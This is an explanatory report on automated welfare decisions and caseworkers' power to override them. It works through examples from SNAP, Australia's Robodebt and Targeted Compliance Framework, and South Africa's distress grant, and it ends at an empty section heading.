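# Human review of automated welfare decisions: the power to override and the detection of sudden changes in a household

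## How automated benefit decisions are made and where people review them

Welfare agencies in many countries use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay. The software uses data about a household to produce an automated recommendation to approve or refuse the claim, pay a particular amount, or investigate. A caseworker, the official who handles the claim, may be able to replace that recommendation with a different result before it takes effect. This is called an override.

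Human review matters because the software relies on records of past circumstances. A person can lose a job or fall ill in a day, but the agency's files may take months to show it, if they ever do. In one legal challenge to these systems, South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a national distress grant unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

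### Rules, matches and scores

The simplest systems apply fixed rules to data and produce an amount or a yes or no. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gives the example of Portugal's online calculators, which let citizens work out their entitlement in advance using the same legal formula that the administration applies. Such a formula involves no prediction, and anyone can check it. It can still give the wrong result if the data is wrong, for example if the wage on file is out of date.

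Other systems match records, comparing what a claimant has declared with data from tax offices, employers, death registers or banks, and produce an alert when they find a discrepancy. Some agencies connect the alert directly to the payment. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes a bot in Texas that compares death records with case files for SNAP, the federal food benefit that American states administer. When the bot finds a perfect match for a person living alone, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. In Serbia, a registry called the Social Card has checked claimants' income and possessions since March 2022. More than 60,000 people lost social assistance in the registry's first four years, according to A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out*. Some of those households may have stopped qualifying,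 so the losses alone do not prove that mistakes were made.

Scores are probabilities or rankings produced by statistical models trained on past cases. Some models produce poverty scores, which estimate a household's living standard from traits such as its housing, while others predict which SNAP cases contain a payment error. According to Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), some variables in the SNAP models work because they stand in for missing facts. For instance, housing costs divided by gross income can suggest unreported income. But that ratio also rises when wages fall and the rent stays the same, so the model may be unable to distinguish a family with hidden earnings from one whose main earner has just stopped working.

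An automated system's power over a benefit decision depends on the role the agency gives it, not on the technique it uses. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's complaints body for federal agencies, lists systems that make a decision, recommend one, summarise a file for an official or only gather facts. A simple formula may end a payment without human review, while a complex model may only sort a queue. Sorting also matters because it determines whose file a person opens.

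### Where a person can act

The first opportunity for human review comes when someone enters the information. A caseworker who interviews a claimant can hear about an injury that no database records. American law partly protects this step by requiring states to use civil servants, hired on merit, for SNAP interviews, eligibility decisions and case changes that may affect benefits, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's staffing guidance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also warns that narrow questions and labels on forms can leave an agency deciding without enough information, and without knowing that anything is missing.

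A person can also act after the software has produced a result and before it takes effect. In Georgia, a bot fills in certain SNAP renewals and flags mismatches, but a worker has to certify the household. In Illinois, a bot processes a periodic report on its own if the household has ticked "no change", and creates a task for a worker if the report is incomplete or mentions a change. This is sensible for the many households in which nothing has changed, but if a household's circumstances have worsened and it ticks "no change" by mistake, no worker reviews its report.

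Once the decision is in force, the claimant has to request an internal review by the same agency or appeal to a separate body, such as a tribunal or court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to offer an internal review even where no statute provides one, and to consider letting people dispute third-party data. Reviews and appeals can correct a wrong decision, but the household may go without the money in the meantime. Amnesty International found that long and complicated appeals in Serbia discouraged some people who had lost their assistance.

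### Permission to override and the means to do it

The power to override an automated decision depends on both law and practice. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, asks departments to settle who is responsible for an automated decision and what happens when an official substitutes another. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says the law must name a responsible person by position or title, usually a minister or the head of an agency. This gives a court someone to hold accountable but does little for a claimant, because the named person has probably never seen the file, and the caseworker who has seen it may have no power to change the outcome.

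A caseworker who has permission to override an automated decision still needs software that accepts the change, or a way to work around it. Washington State's benefits system, ACES, miscalculates food benefits when a baby is born between the application and the interview. Washington DSHS's *Change of Circumstances* (2015), a staff manual that the state's social services department revised in October 2025, tells workers to leave the baby out of the first month, calculate the benefit with and without the child, and issue the difference by hand. In the manual's example, a couple applies on 10 July and the baby is born on 20 July. The household would get $250 as three people and $180 as two. The worker divides the $70 difference by the 21 days from the application to the 30th, which gives $3.33 a day, then multiplies that by the 11 days from the birth to the 30th, which gives $36.63, and rounds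 down to $36. The household gets this money because the department has acknowledged the fault in writing and given staff a tool to issue the payment themselves.

In Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out*, a Serbian claimant said her social worker told her that the office believed the Social Card registry because it came from the government, and the matter ended there. She suspected that the registry had counted short seasonal jobs and a one-off training grant as regular income. This is one person's account, but it fits Frota's broader description of a registry whose design reduced social workers' discretion to check circumstances through home visits.

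Time, evidence and the fear of a penalty also limit what staff do. Timothy Scott, a professor of social work, argues in a 2026 opinion piece that Connecticut's benefits offices measure call times and pending tasks, so a worker who stays on the line to fix a failed upload may damage their own figures. Many caseworkers also lose expertise in their own field as automated systems are introduced, according to AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries. They may then have little idea when to disagree with the computer, even if they have every legal right to do so.

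### How a system misses a sudden change

Software can miss a change in a household in four ways:

- The record arrives late. In an example from the Washington DSHS manual, a man called Philip starts a job in December, the alert reaches the agency in March, and the worker must hold it until the next scheduled review because it is more than 60 days old.
- Nobody records the fact. If a Washington household on food benefits does not report a change in its medical costs, a worker who hears of it may not contact the household about it, and can act only on proof from someone else.
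- An averaging period hides it. Michigan's former unemployment system averaged an applicant's whole income instead of reading individual paychecks, which created false discrepancies, as Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) recounts.
- The system misreads an entry. A charity paid about 170 euros into a Serbian woman's bank account for her daughter's funeral, and the registry flagged it as income that disqualified her from assistance, Amnesty International reported.

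Record lag is the delay between an event and its appearance in the data, as in Philip's case. Waiting resolves it, but the household suffers in the meantime. Waiting does not help if nobody recorded the fact. If an entry has been misread, someone has to explain it, and the claimant may not know which entry it is. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* describes Bogdan, a father of four, whom the Serbian system refused in 2023 over 90,000 dinars (770 euros) in a bank account. He said he had no bank account. The welfare office could not tell him anything about it and left him to find proof that it did not exist.

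### A worked example: an injury in March

Suppose a warehouse worker is paid on the last day of each month and receives a small benefit on top of her wages. She injures her back on 10 March and gets no sick pay. On 15 April her relatives lend her $600. The agency reviews her case every January, and the tax year ends in December. Few agencies would use every source in the table, and real dates vary by country, but the order is still useful.

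| Date | Event or source | What the agency could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Injury | Nothing |
| 31 March | Payroll feed | A smaller wage, with no reason given |
| 15 April | Bank check | A $600 deposit if the relatives use a transfer; nothing if they lend cash |
| 30 April | Payroll feed | No wage, which could also mean that she resigned or that the employer filed late |
| January | Yearly review | The injury and the loan, if the form asks and she explains |
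| Following spring | Tax record | A lower total for the year, without the month of the fall and without the loan |
| No fixed date | Household survey | The injury, if an interviewer happens to call while she is off work |

The bank check detects the injured claimant's loan two weeks before the payroll feed shows a month without wages. During those two weeks, the agency's latest information is that she has received money. A system that treats deposits as income could cut her benefit when she most needs it, even though all its data is accurate. If her employer had paid sick pay through the payroll, the injury would have taken even longer to show up in the feed.

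### The duty to report changes

The worker could tell the agency about a change before it appears in most of these records, and agencies rely on claimants to do so. Britain's tax authority shares income data with the country's benefits department, yet East Ayrshire Council's *Change of circumstances health issues* still advises claimants to report every change in income.

The changes a claimant must report depend on the programme. Under the Washington DSHS rules for Basic Food, the state's version of SNAP, a household must report income above 130% of the federal poverty level, a substantial lottery or gambling win, and a drop below 20 hours of work a week for an adult who must meet a work requirement. The deadline is normally the 10th of the month after the change. A change in income counts from the first paycheck that shows it, so if a raise first appears in a paycheck on 10 November, the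 household has until 10 December to report it.

A fall in wages is not on that list. The household may report one voluntarily, and staff must then act on it. The worker must ask for proof if the fall in income will raise the benefit, but if a reported change will cut the benefit, the worker makes the cut after giving notice, without asking for proof. A household that supplies proof within ten days can expect the increase from the start of the next month; otherwise, the increase starts the month after the proof arrives. The department's own ten-day deadline for processing changes does not cover falls in income that need proof. One reason for the difference is that people have little motive to invent a pay rise, but the proof requirement burdens households that have just lost income and now need a letter from an employer.

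Washington also ignores short-lived changes. Staff adjust the benefit only if they expect the change to last at least a month beyond the month of the report, which in the manual's examples means to the end of the following month. Suppose the injured warehouse worker will be off work for ten weeks and expects to return on 20 May. If she reports her loss of wages on 31 March, it counts because it will last through April. If she reports it a day later, she gets no adjustment because the loss would have to last through May.

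British claimants face a broader duty. The government page *Report a change of circumstances* tells people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to report changes as soon as they happen. In an example from Shelter's *How a change of circumstances affects universal credit*, parents have a baby in early December and report it by the end of their monthly period on 11 December, so they receive the child element backdated to 12 November. Reporting after the period ends can lose claimants money or leave them with a debt.

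People in a crisis may miss such dates for ordinary reasons. Households may not realise that they must report even a temporary rise in income, as APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) notes. An injured person often cannot say how long the injury will last. An employer who holds the proof may no longer answer, and Scott describes claimants whose phone data runs out during an upload. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a British minister said that claimants missed £3.7 billion in benefits, or 1.2%, in the financial year 2025-26 by not reporting their correct circumstances. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) explains that this rate is a share of all benefit spending. It covers unreported circumstances of every sort, so it does not show how much of the loss followed a crisis. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) does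 not class this money as underpaid, because it counts only officials' mistakes as underpayments.

### Exclusion errors, inclusion errors and what a reviewer sees

An agency makes an exclusion error when it refuses or underpays someone who qualifies, and an inclusion error when it pays someone who does not. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's annual quality report for 2023, the United States measures errors in SNAP with two samples, one of households that receive benefits and one of households that a state has refused, suspended or cut off.

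The sample of paid households gives the payment error rate, which was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined (USDA, 2026). The sample of refusals and terminations gives a second rate, which the press often misreads. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts it at 44.5% for 2023, but that figure includes late letters, unclear notices and faulty procedure. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, or about one in six. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) treats the whole of the following year's rate, 43.81%, as wrongful denials and terminations, which considerably overstates the problem.

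FRAC's argument about incentives is stronger. The payment error rate does not count wrongful refusals, so a state that refused every applicant would have a rate of zero. Under a 2025 federal law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5% to 15% of their SNAP benefit costs, in most cases as early as October 2027. Michigan has responded with an AI tool that scans cases before payment and picks those most likely to contain a payment error. The state told reporters for the Daily Press article that its staff still make the decisions, but they make them on cases that the tool has selected for one kind of mistake.

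A reviewer who sees only those cases can stop a wrong payment, or raise one that is too low if the household's papers show it. But those cases don't include a family the state wrongly refused last month, or an injured worker whose file looks normal because her last recorded wage was a full one. A reviewer who handles only refusals can restore a benefit, but never sees the households that still receive one after their income has recovered. The two federal samples cover both payments and refusals, though APHSA puts the payment sample at only about 1,000 cases per state each year, which is enough to estimate an error rate but far too few to correct a caseload. Some exclusions are not counted as errors in either sample. FRAC points out that if an applicant is refused because they could not reach a caseworker for the required interview, the official statistics class the refusal as correct.

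## Australia's unemployment payments: averaged income and automatic cancellation

Australian governments have twice used software to take money unlawfully from people on unemployment benefits. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed officials from the calculation of debts and billed people for benefits they were entitled to keep. The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, penalises people who repeatedly miss appointments or job-search tasks. For more than two years, its software cancelled payments without a legally required decision. An official still considered each case, but nobody used the power to let a person keep the payment.

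### Robodebt: a year's wages divided by 26

People on Australian unemployment benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Robodebt divided the tax office's annual income figure for a person by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

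Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. Her tax record shows A$26,000, and dividing it by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The size of the false debt depends on the income test. In a simplified test, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

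| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, but the worker owes none of it. Averaging also understates her wages in the first half of the year, but she claimed nothing then, so the two errors do not cancel out.

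An average gives the right income for every fortnight only if the person earned the same amount in each. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data showing that many claimants' earnings varied between fortnights. Waiting for better data would not help the worker, because her tax record is already accurate and complete. The yearly total does not show when she stopped earning, which is the one fact that entitles her to the benefit. Michigan's unemployment system had the same flaw.

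### The checks that staff no longer made

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch between tax data and reported earnings would investigate, and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding that the recipient owed money. Robodebt replaced this investigation with a letter that sent the recipient to a website, the Online Compliance Intervention, to confirm or correct the figures. If the recipient did not respond, or could not say what they had earned in each fortnight, the system used their average fortnightly income instead. Some people had to find payslips from employers they had left years earlier.

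This reversed the burden of proof by making people show that they did not owe money, when the government should have had to show that they did. Carney lists this among the scheme's legal faults, along with its failure to apply the correct standard of proof. Average income is not a reliable guide to what a person earned in any particular fortnight, so the government had no real evidence for the debts.

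The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt.

Putting an official back at the end of the process would not have solved the problem, because someone who saw only the averaged figure and the fortnightly reports would have found the same discrepancy as the software. The old process was safer because the officer could get the missing dates from an employer, and because the agency had to do that work itself.

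### The courts, the Royal Commission and the corruption findings

One recipient challenged her debt in *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the government conceded. In its November 2019 orders, the Federal Court described the debt decision as irrational in the legal sense because no evidence could support it. A class action followed, and in his 2021 judgment in that case Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration".

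A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes its finding that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". The Commission also blamed careless design and officials who suppressed concerns.

The Commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language on their websites where they use automation and how it works, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated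 decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

Published rules would probably have exposed the averaging much sooner, because anyone with irregular earnings could have seen the flaw. But neither recommendation requires an official to approve a debt before the agency demands the money. Carney concludes that later reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual cases but neglect harm that a system does to many people at once.

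External oversight bodies also depend on the information officials give them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 by saying that Robodebt would not involve averaging. The other misled the Ombudsman in 2017, two years before the court case, partly by leaving legal advice from 2014 out of a response to his office. The Ombudsman had the power to investigate the scheme, and the advice bore directly on whether it was legal. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key parts of what they had told its investigators.

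A further settlement in September 2025 cost A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Carney puts the total bill at A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people stand to receive compensation, and the government planned a law to exempt it from tax and from income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the income-test exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced the benefit of someone still claiming it.

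### How the Targeted Compliance Framework leads to a cancellation

People on unemployment benefits must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. For most, an outside organisation called an employment services provider sets these tasks and records whether people complete them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides financial penalties.

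Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider interviews them, and after five in six months Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their requirements. If it decides they can, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. A third failure cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. Even before any penalty, the usual rates of the main unemployment payment in 2025, A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, were below the A$978 that researchers estimated as the poverty line for a single adult.

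A Services Australia officer had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse for each failure in the Penalty Zone. If the officer accepted an excuse, the payment continued. Otherwise the officer recorded the failure, and on a third failure the software cancelled the payment at once.

Until 8 April 2022 this matched the law, under which the head of DEWR "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response given the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes include the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

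The second decision could matter a great deal to a household in crisis. A man might forget an appointment in the week that his partner loses her job. He would have no good excuse, but an officer could reasonably conclude that the couple should not also lose his benefit for four weeks. The software had no step at which the officer could enter that conclusion.

### Why the cancellations were unlawful

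The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations made under this rule between April 2022 and July 2024 were contrary to law. Parliament had created a discretion, but the software cancelled payments without it and the officers never considered it. Automation alone did not make the cancellations unlawful, because Australian social security law allows DEWR's head to arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own.

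This is a watchdog's formal opinion and does not have the force of a judgment like the one in *Amato*. But it follows the wording of the statute closely, and DEWR accepted all the recommendations.

Nobody updated the software to reflect the amendment because DEWR thought the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. DEWR's policy team assumed that the legal team understood the automated process, and the legal team assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss the change. After a meeting four days later, DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

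Quality checks did not catch the error. DEWR's reviews and training mainly covered the content of individual decisions, and its software tests compared the system with the department's business rules. Those rules were inconsistent with the law, so a system that followed them would have passed. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions that lacked legal support, but it was also based on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

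Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear at first, but found that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

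In September 2024 DEWR paused cancellations under a separate rule, for people who fail to get back in touch after a suspension, but the system went on to cancel the payments of another 45 people. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened a type of cancellation DEWR had paused seven months earlier, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes.

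The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fair procedure, transparency and bias. DEWR drafted the framework but delayed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would fit the government's wider work on automated decisions. Three years after Parliament required the rules, DEWR still had not issued them, which left job seekers without that protection. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

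Two programming errors also kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and the fixes created a third error that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The review also compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which relied on a high degree of automation, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*. Any automation they used was mostly for analysis rather than enforcement.

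### What the officers could see

The Ombudsman's second report, published in December 2025, examined how people had reached the point of cancellation. The cancellation rule had led to 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. First Nations Australians made up 46% of those affected, but averaged 16% of people using the provider service over most of the same period. The files of 24% of those affected showed at least one recognised vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic break-up.

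Services Australia's officers relied on what providers had recorded and on what the person told them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched recordings of interviews and found that the providers' background notes were often minimal and generic. In the cases his office examined, the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and whether they would share personal details with an officer they had never dealt with.

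Between July and September 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments of people with providers, and found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. Some may have told their provider earlier without the provider recording it.

The conversations about excuses also changed many results. Officers looked into 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after speaking to the job seeker. The agency's breakdown of the reasons, which starts three months later, includes:

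- a medical condition (21%)
- confusion about the requirement (21%)
- a major personal crisis (10%)
- care for a sick relative, bereavement or childcare (9%)
- homelessness (5%)

Illness, crisis, caring or bereavement, and homelessness together account for 45%. A record of missed appointments does not show such problems, though not all of them were sudden.

The officers could therefore override a provider's report, and often did, but only by accepting an excuse for the missed task. The person's payment had usually stopped before the conversation. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspends a payment immediately after a failure, while people in the earlier stages get five working days to respond. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days, but Services Australia did not accept this, saying that the policy was DEWR's to decide. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s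 report* (December 2025), DEWR said it accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

Challenging a result was difficult. Job seekers could not appeal the outcome of a capability assessment, and Services Australia did not review demerits. The standard cancellation letter said that the person had no reasonable excuse, without explaining why, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's office watched, the officer imposed a penalty without mentioning that right.

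### Why estimates range from 964 to 310,000 people

The figure of 964 covers only people who lost payments under the rule on persistent failures. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimated that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, as The Point (2026) reported.

The estimate is so much larger because it covers the reconnection rule. When the system suspends someone's payment, the person receives instructions for getting it back, such as attending a new appointment, and by law has four weeks from that day to follow them. The software started counting from the day it notified them of the original failure, typically two days earlier. If someone learned of the failure on 1 March and received the instructions on 3 March, the four weeks should have run to 31 March, but the software cancelled the payment on 29 March.

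DEWR has since acknowledged, in *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, that the system generally applied these cancellations too early from 7 December 2020. If nearly every cancellation under the rule came too soon, nearly every one was open to challenge. The Antipoverty Centre, which campaigns for people on benefits, says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in a single year under the rules that DEWR later paused. At that rate, a rough estimate for December 2020 to September 2024 is just over 300,000 cancellations, although one person can have more than one.

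Probably fewer people lost money because of the error. Someone who had found a job and stopped claiming would have lost the payment two days later anyway. The error hurt people who would have made contact in the last day or two, perhaps after leaving hospital. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). DEWR describes them as the people most likely to be eligible.

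### How the two failures differ

Under Robodebt's standard process, no official could override a debt before the recipient heard about it. To prevent incorrect debts, the government needed both pay records for each fortnight and a person to check the result.

The framework already included officers who could ask about illness, caring duties or a crisis at home. The law allowed them to spare someone, but they had no practical way to do so, because they had no instruction to make the second decision and the software had no step between recording the failure and cancelling the payment. In the aged care case that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2026, by contrast, the rules themselves stopped assessors from changing a computed result.

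Robodebt harmed far more people than the rule on persistent failures, but its flaw was easier to see. Anyone with old payslips could show that an averaged figure was wrong. A cancellation file under the framework looked like a proper human decision because it recorded an official's investigation and a finding that the person had no excuse. An auditor who checked only whether an official had taken part would have approved all 985 cancellations.

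### Compensation and the return of cancellations

DEWR chose to compensate only those of the 964 people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion properly. It recommended compensation for 603 of the 964 (63%) based on information already in its own computer systems. Some of that information may have arrived after the cancellations, but an officer who had asked the second question would probably have found, in many cases, a reason in the file not to cancel the payment.

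The department asked the other 361 people for more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of them (69%) were then recommended for compensation. A second check of the department's own records added another 11 people. Those who replied probably had stronger cases, but it seems unlikely that almost none of the others had a claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unfair to ask people for evidence about events up to three years old when the agencies had made the error. As in Robodebt, recipients had to supply proof that the government should have gathered at the time.

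By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to claim separately, and nobody had done so by that date.

The scheme for the wider group, which began sending invitations in October 2026, requires less evidence. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and DEWR asks for little proof of other losses up to A$250. But everyone has to apply, whereas most of the 964 received a recommendation without sending anything in. The scheme covers psychiatric illness but not stress or anxiety alone, although the Ombudsman had urged DEWR to take stress and trauma into account.

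After the Ombudsman's first report, the head of DEWR promised in *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful. In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers who would consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed obligations. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre told The Point that extra staff at Services Australia would do nothing for the far larger number of people who have their payments suspended by providers. According to the Ombudsman, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in the 2023-24 financial year, and 6,895 of those people went on to receive a financial penalty. The new decision-makers deal with the penalties, but a suspension can leave someone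 without rent money well before a case reaches them.

On 19 October 2026 DEWR announced it would restore some of the cancellation powers a week later. Five organisations from its advisory group objected that the department had left important questions unanswered. The cancellations resumed anyway, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) says the restored rules still allow the system to cancel a payment without human oversight.

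## South Africa's distress grant: loans counted as income and appeals without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, checks recipients' bank deposits every month, so it avoids Robodebt's mistake of spreading a year's wages over periods without work. But the check adds up deposits regardless of what they were for, so a person who borrows money to get through a bad month can lose the grant because of the loan.

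### The grant and its income limit

The government created the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdown. It is the only state support for able-bodied adults of working age that does not depend on past contributions. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving "income or financial support". The means limit is R624 a month. When the government set it in August 2022, it was close to the official food poverty line, the monthly cost of enough food for one adult.

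The food poverty line has since risen to R855, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement from the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two groups that challenged the grant's rules in court. The grant's income limit has not changed, so someone with R700 a month cannot afford enough food but is still over the limit.

### One application, step by step

Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, and the investigative journalist May, in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, describe the process in detail:

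1. The applicant fills in an online form, available only in English, and gives a mobile number. SASSA's offices take applications for every other grant but not for this one.
2. The form asks how the applicant usually gets basic necessities, and how much money they received in the last month, including gifts and help from anyone.
3. SASSA's software looks for the applicant in government databases, including the population register, the grants register, the government payroll, and the tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records.
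4. SASSA sends a file of applicants to the banks. Each bank adds up the money that entered a person's account in the month and reports whether it came to more than R624.
5. The applicant sees a result online: approved, declined or "referred". A referral usually means that SASSA suspects fraud and wants the person to prove their identity by facial recognition.
6. An approved applicant gets a payment date. A declined applicant has 90 days to appeal, also online.

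SASSA repeats the checks every month without a new application. No official has to look at the case before the result goes out. Brenton van Vrede, the SASSA manager in charge of grant operations, told May's colleagues that the bank assessment was "all IT-driven".

The regulations call the database and bank checks a "proxy means test". That term usually refers to a poverty score, but the South African checks look for actual payments or signs of them.

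### How a loan becomes income

The regulations do not define "income" or "financial support", and SASSA treats every deposit as one or the other. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA declined her because the bank check had found additional income. May reports that she told the High Court the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

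Suppose a woman has no earnings, and her uncle lends her R700 for food and electricity, which she will repay when she finds work. If he sends the loan by bank transfer, her deposits exceed the limit by R76 and she loses that month's R370 grant. Whether she loses it depends on how he gives her the money. The table leaves out the grant itself.

| What happens in the month | Deposits the bank counts | Result | Her regular income |
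|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | R0 | Approved | R0 |
| Her uncle lends R700 by transfer | R700 | Declined | R0 |
| Her uncle lends R700 in cash | R0 | Approved | R0 |
| He sends R350 this month and R350 next month | R350 each month | Approved twice | R0 |
| Her mother, who has no account, receives R700 through hers | R700 | Declined | R0 |
| She has a steady job that pays R700 a month in cash | R0 | Approved | R700 |

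The woman with the steady job is the only one over the income limit, yet she passes the check. Some poverty scores based on household surveys leave out debts, but this check goes further by counting a new loan as household income.

Repaying the loan can cause the same problem. If the uncle also receives the grant and she returns the R700 in one transfer, his account goes over the limit. The two of them could then lose R740 in grants because of one R700 loan.

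The decision also comes late. According to Howson and colleagues, the state's lead counsel told the High Court that SASSA assessed an October application using August's data. May reports that SASSA's contracts with six banks, which run from March 2025 to July 2027, provide for data from the previous month. Either way, the borrower has probably spent the loan by the time she loses the grant.

The delay affects newly unemployed people too. Suppose a man receives his last wage on 31 August and applies in September. With a two-month delay, SASSA would judge him on his July wages in September and his August wages in October, and would first approve him in November. With a one-month delay, it would approve him in October. He earns nothing during the wait, and his bank records contain no error for anyone to correct.

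### Old insurance and student aid records

Government databases are often much more out of date than bank data. Van Vrede told May's colleagues that people file tax returns only once or twice a year, which could leave SASSA with information 18 months old. Employers did not always update the records of the Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF), which pays workers who lose formal jobs. He admitted that these records had excluded many eligible people from early versions of the grant.

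A man whose employer never reported his dismissal may still be listed as a worker in the UIF database. A woman who has left university may still be listed by the National Student Financial Aid Scheme (NSFAS), which paid an allowance of R1,375 a month in 2024. Neither receives anything, but a match suggests that they have support.

SASSA gives the reasons for these refusals as "Uif_registered" and "Nsfas_registered", but being registered with either body does not disqualify anyone under the regulations. Howson and colleagues could not establish whether SASSA checks that any money is being paid.

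The groups that went to court cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU that described the unemployment data as one to two years old. Because South Africans often move in and out of jobs, SALDRU estimated that these old records led SASSA to wrongly reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. This is not a current error rate. The estimate predates SASSA's checks of every applicant's bank account, and the agency has since claimed that the databases are updated more regularly.

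### Evidence on wrongful refusals

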